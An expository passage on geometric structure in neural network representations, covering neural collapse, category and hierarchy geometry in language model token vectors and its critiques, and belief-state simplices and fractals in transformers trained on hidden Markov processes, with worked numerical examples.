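Papyan and colleagues give a related argument from information theory. A designer chooses C class averages of length at most 1, random noise with variance σ² disturbs them, and a linear classifier guesses the class. As the noise shrinks, the error probability falls roughly as exp(−β/σ²), where β is one eighth of the squared distance between the two closest averages. In a regular simplex, every squared distance is 2C/(C−1), so β = C/(4(C−1)). They prove that this is the highest possible β and that only regular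 simplices reach it. For four classes, β is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for perpendicular averages of length 1.

These arguments identify the best arrangement but don't show that training must find it. Papyan and colleagues left that question to future research. They noted that ordinary training seems to reach the solution an ideal designer would choose.

### The limits of neural collapse

All the datasets in these experiments were balanced, with the same number of training images per class. Papyan and colleagues discarded images from MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN (house numbers) to balance them. Balance matters because the argument for equal angles depends on all classes counting equally in the loss. If one class had a hundred times as many images as another, mistakes on it would contribute far more to the loss, and there would be no reason to expect training to separate every pair of classes equally.

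The layer also needs at least C−1 dimensions to contain the simplex. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the predicted cosine is about −0.001, so the angle is hard to distinguish from a right angle.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that neural collapse is a matter of degree. Its characteristics appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen gradually during it.

It is uncertain how collapse on the training data relates to performance on new images. In the 2020 experiments, test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, including DenseNet, where it dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse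 on test images. It also reports several settings in which networks with more collapse on the training data performed worse, both on the original task and when their features were transferred to another. One plausible reason is that a fully collapsed layer has lost the similarities between classes and the differences within them, which another task might need. For example, a regular simplex places cats as far from dogs as from trucks.

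Language models also end in a linear classifier, with one class per token, but they don't meet the conditions for neural collapse. Some tokens are far more common than others, and there are usually far more tokens than dimensions, as in GPT-2. Many contexts also have several acceptable next tokens, so their activations shouldn't converge on a single corner.

Zhao, Thrampoulidis and colleagues extended the theory to this case in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) by labeling each context with a probability distribution over next tokens. In their analysis, contexts that allow the same set of next tokens collapse together, but only within a particular subspace. The resulting shape depends on which tokens can follow which contexts and need not be a regular simplex.

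### Categories as vectors in language models

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied how a language model represents categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. They analyzed the unembedding vectors, which are the output layer's token vectors. The probability of token y in context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation for x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector for y.

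As with queries and keys, the angles between these token vectors are not meaningful by themselves, because doubling every token vector along one axis and halving every final activation along the same axis changes the angles but not the probabilities.

Park and colleagues address this problem with the causal inner product, which measures angles so that concepts are perpendicular when they can vary independently. The changes from male to female ("king" to "queen") and from English to French ("king" to "roi") are two such concepts, because a word can have any combination of gender and language.

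In practice, they estimate this inner product by whitening the token vectors. They subtract the average vector and rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, the whitened vector is

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(γ(y) − average).

Suppose centred vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

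In earlier work, Park's team had represented contrasts such as male and female as directions. A category such as "animal" has no natural opposite, so they represent it by a vector ℓ_animal whose length also matters. Adding a multiple of this vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. In whitened coordinates, adding α·ℓ_animal multiplies the odds of "tiger" over "dog" by

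exp(α·ℓ_animal·(g(tiger) − g(dog))).

This factor equals 1 for every α only if both words have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. The same reasoning applies to every pair of animal words and every pair of non-animal words. Centring puts the non-animal words' dot products near zero. Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ_animal so that each animal word's projection onto its direction lands at the vector's tip.

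A category with several members, such as the classes of animals, then becomes the polytope whose corners are the members' vectors. Park and colleagues called these figures simplices in the abstract of their first version, in June 2024. Their workshop slides from July included a theorem that k categories form a simplex with k corners if the model can produce every possible assignment of probabilities to them. In the published version, they make the weaker claim that the figures are polytopes. They don't claim in any version that the corners are equally far apart.

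### Right angles between levels of a hierarchy

The prediction about hierarchies is more specific. Every mammal is an animal, so the mammal vector should have the same dot product with ℓ_animal as an animal word does. This means that ℓ_animal·ℓ_mammal = |ℓ_animal|², and subtracting the right side from the left gives

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "reptile" should therefore both be perpendicular to the animal vector, so the difference between mammal and reptile should be too. Park and colleagues also predict that successive steps, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, are perpendicular to each other, and that the plant–animal difference is perpendicular to the mammal–reptile difference.

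If these predictions hold, a mammal vector is the sum of a general part and several perpendicular refinements. Moving from mammal to reptile would then change the kind of animal the vector represents without weakening its representation of "animal". This extends the linear representation hypothesis without contradicting it.

Park and colleagues tested the predictions on Gemma-2B, whose token vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and on LLaMA-3. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. In Gemma, concepts close together in WordNet had more similar vectors, a pattern that disappeared when the researchers shuffled the vectors. The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's was also nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. In plots of the animal categories, the words clustered near, but not exactly on,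 the corners of the polytope.

### The objection from random words

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects. These also formed simplices, and their plots showed similar right angles. Plots of real animal categories still showed such angles when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors.

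The objection holds for the simplices, because almost any four lists of words would form a tetrahedron, regardless of what the model had learned about them. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. A further random vector would almost never land inside the tetrahedron either, because the tetrahedron occupies only three dimensions.

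The claim that a tetrahedron is regular is much stronger, because all six edges must have the same length. Neural collapse is a claim of this kind, but in a high-dimensional space even equal angles need to be compared with the angles between random vectors. The cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02 away from zero, so four random vectors of equal length already form a nearly regular tetrahedron. The evidence for neural collapse is more convincing than equal angles alone would be, because Papyan and colleagues followed the same networks through training and saw the angles become more uniform as the variation within classes shrank.

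The right angles between levels of a hierarchy are harder to dismiss. Park and colleagues predict that the difference between a child vector and its parent is perpendicular to the parent. Golechha and colleagues point out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and that whitening pushes token vectors further towards right angles, but neither effect would produce this pattern. If the animal and mammal vectors were perpendicular and equally long, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal would make an angle of 135° with ℓ_animal. A right angle requires the two vectors to have a specific positive dot product. When Park's team paired concepts with random parents, the right angles disappeared.

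The way the vectors are estimated can still produce the required overlap. Suppose that all whitened token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that the vector for a category is the average of its words' vectors. A parent category with 100 words has a vector of squared length 1/100. If a child category consists of any 25 of those words, the dot product of its vector with the parent's is also 1/100. The difference between the two vectors is then exactly perpendicular to the parent's vector, simply because one list of words contains the other, even if the words have nothing in common.

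Kiho Park, the paper's first author, agreed that the original experiments needed more baselines, and his team added them. In one, the team shuffled the token vectors among the words but kept the lists nested. The right angles remained, as this calculation predicts. The team then split the data so that the nesting no longer affected the estimates for parent and child. After the split, only the real vectors kept their right angles.

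This is the most important control in the exchange. In the example above, estimating the child from 25 words outside the parent's list would lower the cosine between the difference and the parent from 0 to −0.45. Gemma's real vectors stay near 0, so words from related categories share something beyond being on the same list.

The dispute also covered emotions. Golechha and colleagues found that words for joy had almost no component along the sadness vector, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied that they hadn't estimated a vector for joy. When he estimated one from their word lists, the sadness vector had a cosine of 0.22 with it and 0.68 with the difference sadness minus joy. The method therefore didn't produce a right angle for two concepts that aren't hierarchically related. His team also argued that some contexts make words for both emotions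 more likely, so the two vectors don't have to be opposites.

Golechha and colleagues' practical concern about steering still applies. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to get one behaviour or subtracting it to get the opposite. If joy isn't the reverse of sadness in these coordinates, subtracting the sadness vector won't necessarily make a text more joyful.

The length of the category vectors may be more informative than the fact that they form a polytope. In an informal replication with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, the random categories also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is because averaging shortens vectors that have no common component. For example, the average of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.1. The vectors for words with related meanings have a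 common component, so their average is longer.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

The surviving right angles might reflect a model organising concepts so that it can change one without affecting others, which is the reasoning behind Park's predictions. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. They found that how often two words appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. Word embeddings such as word2vec learn from these co-occurrences, so the hierarchy should appear in their geometry without any special mechanism.

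Four words show how this works. Suppose "flower" and "tree" are both plants, "bird" and "fish" are both animals, and each word's vector has length 1. Let the dot product be 1/4 within each pair and 1/16 between a plant and an animal. The vectors then vary along four perpendicular directions, and the corresponding eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products measure how much they vary along each:

| What the direction captures | Eigenvalue |
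|---|---|
| What all four words have in common | 1.375 |
| Plants versus animals | 1.125 |
| "Flower" versus "tree" | 0.75 |
| "Bird" versus "fish" | 0.75 |

The broad contrast between plants and animals comes before the finer ones. The contrast between flower and tree is perpendicular to it by symmetry, because flower and tree are equally related to the two animals.

The four words form an irregular tetrahedron. The two edges within the plant and animal pairs have squared length 1.5, while the four edges between plants and animals have squared length 1.875. If all the words were equally related, all six edges would be equal and the last three eigenvalues would be the same. A regular tetrahedron therefore means that its corners have no subgroups. This fits neural collapse, where every pair of classes is equally different under the labels, but one should not expect it from a natural hierarchy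 of words.

Nava and Wyart prove that larger binary trees have the same order of directions, from coarse to fine. They tested this on many small WordNet trees, each with three levels of branching, using word2vec embeddings and the token vectors of Gemma 2B. The main directions matched the theory considerably better than after shuffling the words. This held for Gemma even though the theory describes word2vec, and extending it to the training of transformers remains an open problem.

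Nava and Wyart also repeated Park's test of the difference between child and parent vectors. The angles were close to 90° both in Gemma and in artificial vectors computed only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. Pairing children with random parents gave clearly different angles. This test doesn't fully remove the effect of nested word lists. They estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so about 70% of the words sampled for a child category also appear in its parent's sample. Their comparison of the main directions avoids this problem because it uses the vectors of individual words.

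Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful to a model but that usefulness isn't what causes it. Their results support part of this explanation well, because word statistics are enough to produce approximately the observed angles. The results don't rule out that a language model also benefits from those angles during training, since both accounts predict much the same geometry.

### Families of languages

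In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied Park's method to languages. They used translated word pairs to estimate directions in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the whitened space, English, German, Dutch and Swedish formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a direction for the Germanic family. French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese formed a similar figure.

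The random-word objection applies here too, since four languages would almost always form a tetrahedron. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can make directions nearly perpendicular in large spaces, so they focus on departures from right angles. These departures follow known relationships between languages, and more similar languages lie closer together within each figure. The unequal edges are therefore better evidence of linguistic structure than the tetrahedron itself.

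Adding a language direction to the final activation changed the probabilities of the corresponding words, but it gave only limited control over the text that the models generated and didn't reliably switch it from one language to another.

### Categories in the middle layers

Token vectors are fixed after training and each belongs to a single token, so they can't show how a model represents "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player while it processes a sentence. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for this kind of hierarchical relation in the middle layers of two Llama and two Qwen models. For each level of a hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from a child's activation (such as "Osaka") to its parent's ("Japan"). They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent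 in the space of its children's activations.

They tested these directions on branches of the hierarchy left out when fitting the map. For locations, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent in 52% of cases for research topics, 68% for locations and 93% for organisations. These figures cover only facts that the model had already identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so they measure how it represents those facts.

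Sakata and colleagues also intervened on the activations. For the prompt "Paris is part of", for instance, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more likely than "France" as the model's next word. The interventions succeeded in 35–67% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the subject. One changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player in the model's predictions, but another failed to change LeBron James to a tennis player. Qwen3 14B was much harder to change. On the examples that all four models shared, its success rate for organisms was only 12%.

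Averaging the activations of a parent's children worked less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, these averages identified the correct parent in 29–47% of cases, and interventions using them succeeded in 5–42%. The average position of a category's members, which is a corner of the simplex in neural collapse, is therefore not the best direction for reading or changing the category in these layers.

The relevant information occupied about 150–250 of several thousand dimensions. Different subjects used different subspaces, but the hierarchies within them had similar structures. Compared with token vectors, these results are better evidence that models use hierarchical categories while processing text, and they rely on ordinary directions. They don't test whether the categories form regular simplices or whether parents and children meet at right angles.

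Middle-layer activations also depend on context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared each word's activation in a neutral sentence with its activation in sentences about, for example, its category or a typical situation, using about a thousand words and 23 models. The most important direction explained only 7–15% of the variation in how the words' activations moved between sentences. If a change of sentence moved every word in the same way, one direction would explain nearly all of that variation, and a category's polytope would keep its shape as it moved.

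Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Hu and colleagues also used the pattern of movements in one model to predict movements in another better than chance. Because words in the same sentence frame move by different amounts and in different directions, four categories that form a nearly regular tetrahedron in one frame can form a stretched one in another.

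## Triangles of probability in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

In transformers trained on data from a hidden Markov model, each point of the figure represents a probability distribution over the states of the process that produced the data, whereas in the polytopes of categories only the corners had a clear meaning. Theory predicts which point each input should map to. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found such a triangle in a small network. Later studies explain how the network's layers build the triangle, and one questions whether the network uses it in the form first reported.

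### Hidden Markov models and the Bayesian update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process with a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state or stays where it is. An observer sees only the tokens. Each token x has a matrix Tₓ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

The Zero-One-Random process, for example, repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three hidden states: it emits 0 from S₀, 1 from S₁, and either digit with equal probability from S_R.

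An observer who knows these matrices can update the belief state after every token. If η is the current belief, written as a row with one probability for each hidden state, then Bayes' rule gives the belief after token x:

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

The sum in the denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it.

Suppose an observer of the Zero-One-Random process starts with equal belief in S₀, S₁ and S_R, and sees a 0. If the process was in S₀, it was certain to emit 0 and is now in S₁, which contributes 1/3 to S₁. It can't have been in S₁. If it was in S_R, it had a one-half chance of emitting 0 and is now in S₀, which contributes 1/6 to S₀. This gives (1/6, 1/3, 0). Dividing by the sum of the entries, 1/2, gives the new belief, (1/3, 2/3, 0).

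Repeating this calculation for every sequence produces only seven beliefs:

| Tokens seen | Belief in S₀, S₁, S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

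The seven beliefs are points in a triangle, with these probabilities as their barycentric coordinates. Three lie at the corners, three on the edges and one at the centre.

Three of the beliefs assign equal probabilities to 0 and 1 as the next token but different probabilities to the token after it. A network that predicts only one token at a time doesn't need this difference for its current prediction, but it will need it for the next one. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a well-trained network to represent the whole belief. A theorem supports this expectation for recurrent networks, which carry everything forward in a single state, but Shai and colleagues describe the implication for transformers as much less obvious. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it has less need to keep every distinction at every position.

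### Why the beliefs can form a fractal

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the others with probability 0.075.

An observer of Mess3 who starts with equal belief in the three states updates to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after seeing one A. A second A raises the belief in state A to 0.975, while a B changes the beliefs to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The observer is never certain, because the process may have just changed state. Even an endless run of As raises the belief in state A only to about 0.99.

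Each token maps the triangle of beliefs into a smaller triangle. Whatever the observer believed before, an A moves the belief into a triangle with corners at about (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). B and C each have their own smaller triangle. After a sequence that ends in BA, the belief lies in a still smaller triangle, the image of B's triangle under the map for A. Longer sequences continue this nesting, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains distorted copies of itself at smaller and smaller scales.

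The Zero-One-Random process has no fractal because its current state and the token together determine its next state. An observer who learns the state therefore knows it from then on. In Mess3, any state can follow any other, whichever token appears, so even an observer who knew the current state would be uncertain of the next one.

### The triangle in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They ran it on every possible sequence of up to ten tokens and calculated the correct belief for each. They then used ordinary linear regression to find a matrix W and an offset c that bring Wa + c as close as possible to the belief, where a is the activation in the last layer. The belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it has only two degrees of freedom, and the regression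 amounts to choosing a plane in the 64-dimensional space.

Projected onto that plane, the activations reproduced the triangle and much of the fractal inside it. John and David, in *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure*, describe the fractal as embedded linearly but very noisily.

The same procedure did not produce the fractal at the start of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the regression error fell along with the network's prediction loss. This is evidence that the fractal doesn't come from the architecture alone.

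When Shai and colleagues fitted the regression on a random 20% of the inputs, the fractal also appeared in the other 80%, with a similar error. As another control, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the target shape but breaks its link to the activations. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. They repeated both controls 1,000 times with different random choices. The shuffled result is the most direct evidence against the suspicion that a regression could find any shape in some plane of the 64-dimensional space. The regression also has fewer than 200 adjustable numbers, while there are 88,572 possible sequences of one to ten tokens, so it can't fit each point individually.

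However, a network that represented only its next-token probabilities would also pass the Mess3 test. If b is the belief in state A, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659b, and the same formula holds for B and C. The triangle of beliefs and the triangle of next-token probabilities therefore have the same shape and differ only in size.

### Beliefs beyond the next token

Shai and colleagues used the Random-Random-XOR process to separate the two. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two for the possible values of the first bit, and two for the possible values of the third. The 36 possible beliefs about the current state lie in a 4-simplex, the four-dimensional figure with five corners. In three of the five states, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1,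 so next-token probabilities can't distinguish those three.

The regression failed on the last layer and on every other single layer. It succeeded when Shai's team joined the activations of all layers into one long list. They then compared the distances between beliefs in the network with two sets of correct distances. The distances between the true beliefs matched well, with an R² of 0.95, while the distances between next-token probabilities matched poorly, with an R² of 0.31. (An R² of 1 is a perfect match.)

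The failure in the last layer is consistent with the theory, because that layer only has to supply the next prediction and can discard the rest. The theory doesn't require the beliefs to be split among the other layers. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, and the published controls with held-out and shuffled data are for Mess3. The comparison of distances is still good evidence that the network keeps more than its next prediction, but the 4-simplex doesn't exist at any one point in the network.

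A transformer can predict Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly in its activations. Shai and colleagues cite an example whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. Good prediction may require the information in a belief, but the linear form is an experimental finding about networks trained by gradient descent.

### How attention builds a different fractal

The exact update processes the tokens in order, with each step depending on the previous result. A transformer's attention layer instead handles all earlier positions at once and adds up their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers get around this difference. They trained networks on many versions of Mess3, varying the probability x of moving to each of the other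 states and the probability α of emitting the matching token.

The activations after the whole layer matched the fractal of beliefs, but those between the attention step and the MLP formed a different fractal. They explain this second fractal with a simplified update that starts from equal belief in every state and, for each token, adds the correction that token would justify if it were the only one seen. Older tokens count for less because the process may have changed state since. In Mess3, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step.

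With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, that factor is 0.55. A single A raises the belief in state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 · 0.267 = 0.147. After two As, the simplified belief in state A is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747, compared with an exact value of 0.735. After A and then B, the simplified belief over the three states is (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), compared with an exact belief of (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

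The trained weights closely matched this account. Attention to a token fell by roughly the predicted factor per step and hardly depended on which token it was. The vectors that attention added for A, B and C pointed to the corners of a triangle. But the token embeddings at the first two positions have the opposite sign to the prediction, and Piotrowski's team can't explain why.

Adding corrections can't be the whole computation, because the sum can fall outside the triangle. With the values from the earlier experiment, x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, two As would give state A a probability of 1.29, which is impossible. In the trained networks, the simplified formula fits best when α is between 0.2 and 0.6. The MLP then bends the intermediate fractal into the final one, working on each position separately. Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full mathematical description of this second step.

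Their account also predicts that the network needs more than one attention head when x is above 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3x is then negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so evidence that it was in state A one step ago is evidence against A now. The corrections must therefore alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Two heads could succeed by adding vectors in opposite directions. In the experiments, the network with one head did predict worse and form an incomplete figure, and adding a second head corrected both.

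### Belief spaces that are not simplices

A belief over a finite set of hidden states always lies in a simplex. But some processes can be predicted by tracking a few numbers even though no finite set of hidden states can produce them. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on such processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*.

One of them, the Bloch Walk, has four tokens. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it, while an ordinary HMM would need infinitely many states. The possible states of a qubit form a solid sphere called the Bloch ball, and the beliefs for this process lie in a disk through its centre. The data and the networks are classical, and "quantum" refers only to the most compact description of the process.

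A belief in the disk has two coordinates, u (across) and v (up), and starts at the centre, (0, 0). With the values Riechers' team used, token 0 moves it from there to (0, 0.27). Tokens 1, 2 and 3 would move it the same distance down, right and left. If a 2 follows the 0, the belief moves to (0.27, −0.26), so the 2 also reverses the upward shift from the 0. The chance that the next token is 0 is 0.25 + 0.069v, which starts at 25%, rises to 26.9% after the 0 and falls to 23.2% after the 2.

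Every point on the disk's rim is an extreme state that isn't a mixture of others, whereas a triangle has only three such points, its corners. Each point inside a triangle is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way, but the centre of a disk is halfway between top and bottom and also halfway between left and right. A belief inside the disk therefore has no unique set of weights that could be read as the probabilities of hidden states.

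Riechers and colleagues tested transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on four processes: Mess3, the Bloch Walk, a second quantum process called FRDN, and the Moon process, which neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum system can generate. Linear regression from the layers' joined activations recovered the predicted shape in each case, including the disk and the Moon process's curved pattern. The same regression fit poorly in untrained networks.

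They also tried to fit the beliefs of an ordinary HMM that approximates each process by remembering the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk, this HMM has 64 states, the same as the number of dimensions in each network layer. The angles between beliefs in the networks matched those of the compact description with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. For the approximation, the R² was 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. This rules out the possibility that the networks simply record the last three tokens. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because many of the approximation's beliefs are either identical or perpendicular to each other, and smooth activations would fit those badly anyway.

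The results suggest that the networks represent the smallest set of numbers that determines the probabilities of all future tokens, and this set forms a simplex only for some processes.

### Linear mixtures and nonlinear updates

An affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant offset, takes the activations to the beliefs. The representation is therefore linear in the sense that a linear probe can read each state's probability from the activations.

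The predicted probability of any future sequence of tokens is a linear function of the belief, so the point halfway between two beliefs corresponds to the average of their predicted probabilities. This is why straight lines are the natural geometry here, and the same holds for the disk.

Doubling a belief doesn't make it stronger, and adding two beliefs doesn't give a state in which both hold, because the hidden states are mutually exclusive. The representation fails the scaling condition, one of Olah's two conditions for linear features. A point twice as far from the centre of the triangle represents a different distribution, or no distribution if it lies outside the triangle.

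The update is also nonlinear, because it divides by the probability of the token. If one observer of Mess3 is certain of state A and another is certain of state B, then after the token A their beliefs in state A are 0.99 and 0.37, which average to 0.68. An observer who starts with half the belief on each state ends at 0.91, because state A made the token far more likely than state B did and so gains a larger share. A fixed linear map applied at each token can't produce this result, so the network needs the MLP.

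The simplex also needs more dimensions as the number of hidden states grows, because it has a corner for each one. Shai and colleagues note that for a board game or natural language, it would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. When several hidden processes run at once, the number of joint states is the product of the number of states in each.

### Does regression find what it is told to look for?

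In every regression, researchers calculated the beliefs first and then searched the activations for them. Shuffling shows that this search can fail. Piotrowski and colleagues provide further evidence by finding both fractals with PCA, which uses no information about beliefs, although they sometimes rotated the result slightly to line it up with the theory. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first three components accounted for 98% of the variation in the final activations. The first two accounted for only 77%, so the activations did not lie in a single plane.

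A successful regression may reflect something simpler than a learned belief. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on HMMs with four states and compared linear readouts of the belief from three sources. When the tokens were informative about the states, the readout's error was 0.029 for the trained network, 0.032 for an untrained one and 0.027 for a record of the last four tokens. When the tokens were less informative, the record did clearly better than either network. An untrained transformer still mixes recent tokens into its activations, and in these processes that was enough for a linear readout to approximate the belief.

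This conflicts with the poor fits that Riechers' team got from untrained networks. One possible reason is that Mess3 stays in the same state 90% of the time, while the states in X's main process persist only 25–70% of the time, so older tokens matter less there. Reproducing a fractal or a disk also requires finer detail than achieving a low average error. Whatever the reason, each process needs an untrained network as a control.

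The most serious challenge concerns whether the network uses the beliefs. Shai and colleagues said they hadn't tested whether it uses them to perform Bayesian updates. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) shifted the original Mess3 network's final activation so that the regression would give a different belief, then checked whether the output changed to the next-token probabilities implied by that belief. With ordinary regression, the method that had produced the famous picture, the output barely changed.

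The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty).

Ordinary regression doesn't penalize large weights, so a component that explains little of the belief can still get a large weight. Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the belief, while another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, although the second explains only a twenty-fifth as much of the belief. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 gives them weights of about 0.5 and 0.1. In the Mess3 network, a single component with almost no variance carried 91.5% of the ordinary regression's weight.

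Ridge regression read beliefs less accurately than ordinary regression, with an error about 40 times as large and a visibly distorted triangle. But moving the activation along the ridge plane changed the output mostly as predicted, with about a hundredth of the error from ordinary regression. Emneby and colleagues also found a plane by optimising the interventions directly, without trying to read beliefs. The ridge plane was fairly close to this optimised plane, with a largest angle of 29° between them, compared with 90° for the ordinary regression plane.

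Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem. The ordinary regression was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge regression on sequences left out of the fit. Riechers and colleagues discarded the weakest directions as a safeguard, but this offers less protection because they chose the cut-off by accuracy on held-out data.

The output layer is a plausible cause of the distortion. It computes a score for each of the three tokens, and only the differences between scores matter. These differences are logarithms of probability ratios, so the triangle's straight edges become curves. For example, the log-ratio of token A to token C is 1.92 when state A is certain and 0 when state B is certain, but the belief halfway between them gives 1.36 rather than the average, 0.96. The plane that controls the output should therefore show a triangle with bulging sides. The straight-edged triangle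 requires small corrections from directions that don't affect the output.

The Mess3 network thus has a plane that encodes the belief and affects its predictions, but the sharp fractal in the published pictures is partly a product of the regression. Larger models can have a wider gap between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses. According to *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a linear probe reads beliefs accurately from the language model OLMo-2-1B, but the model's output doesn't change as predicted even when researchers replace the whole residual vector.

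Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output layer, on a process where the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so their test covers only the next prediction. Testing whether a network also uses distinctions that matter only for later tokens would require a similar intervention on Random-Random-XOR, in the layers before the last.

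## The tetrahedron of joint states and its factored form

When several hidden processes run at once, a network can track each one separately instead of representing the simplex of joint states, which grows rapidly with the number of processes. This works only if the network's beliefs about one process don't depend on the state of another. The smallest example has two processes with two states each, and the simplex of their four joint states is a tetrahedron.

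### A curved surface in the tetrahedron

Each process has two states, labeled 0 and 1. The pair therefore has four joint states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the first process's state written first. A belief assigns a probability to each joint state, so it is a point in a tetrahedron with the joint states at its corners. Only one joint state can be true at a time, unlike the features at the corners of the toy-model tetrahedron, which could be active together.

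Suppose an observer gives state 0 a probability of 0.8 in the first process and 0.5 in the second, and learning the state of one process would reveal nothing about the other. The joint probabilities are then products, so the probability of 00 is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, and the whole belief is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

If the two probabilities of state 0 are a and b, the joint belief is (ab, a(1−b), (1−a)b, (1−a)(1−b)). Multiplying the first and last entries gives the same result as multiplying the middle two:

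p₀₀ · p₁₁ = p₀₁ · p₁₀

This equation describes a saddle-shaped surface inside the tetrahedron. The surface includes all four corners and four of the six edges. On the edge from 00 to 01, for example, the first process is certainly in state 0 and only the second is uncertain. The edge from 00 to 11 touches the surface only at its ends, because every belief between them rules out 01 and 10, which makes the states of the two processes perfectly correlated.

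The surface is two-dimensional because a and b determine every point on it, but it bends through all three dimensions of the tetrahedron. PCA on beliefs scattered across it would therefore yield three components.

### Two segments in place of the tetrahedron

The factored form stores a and b along two perpendicular directions. Each ranges from 0 to 1, so together they fill a square. The belief (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) becomes the point (0.8, 0.5).

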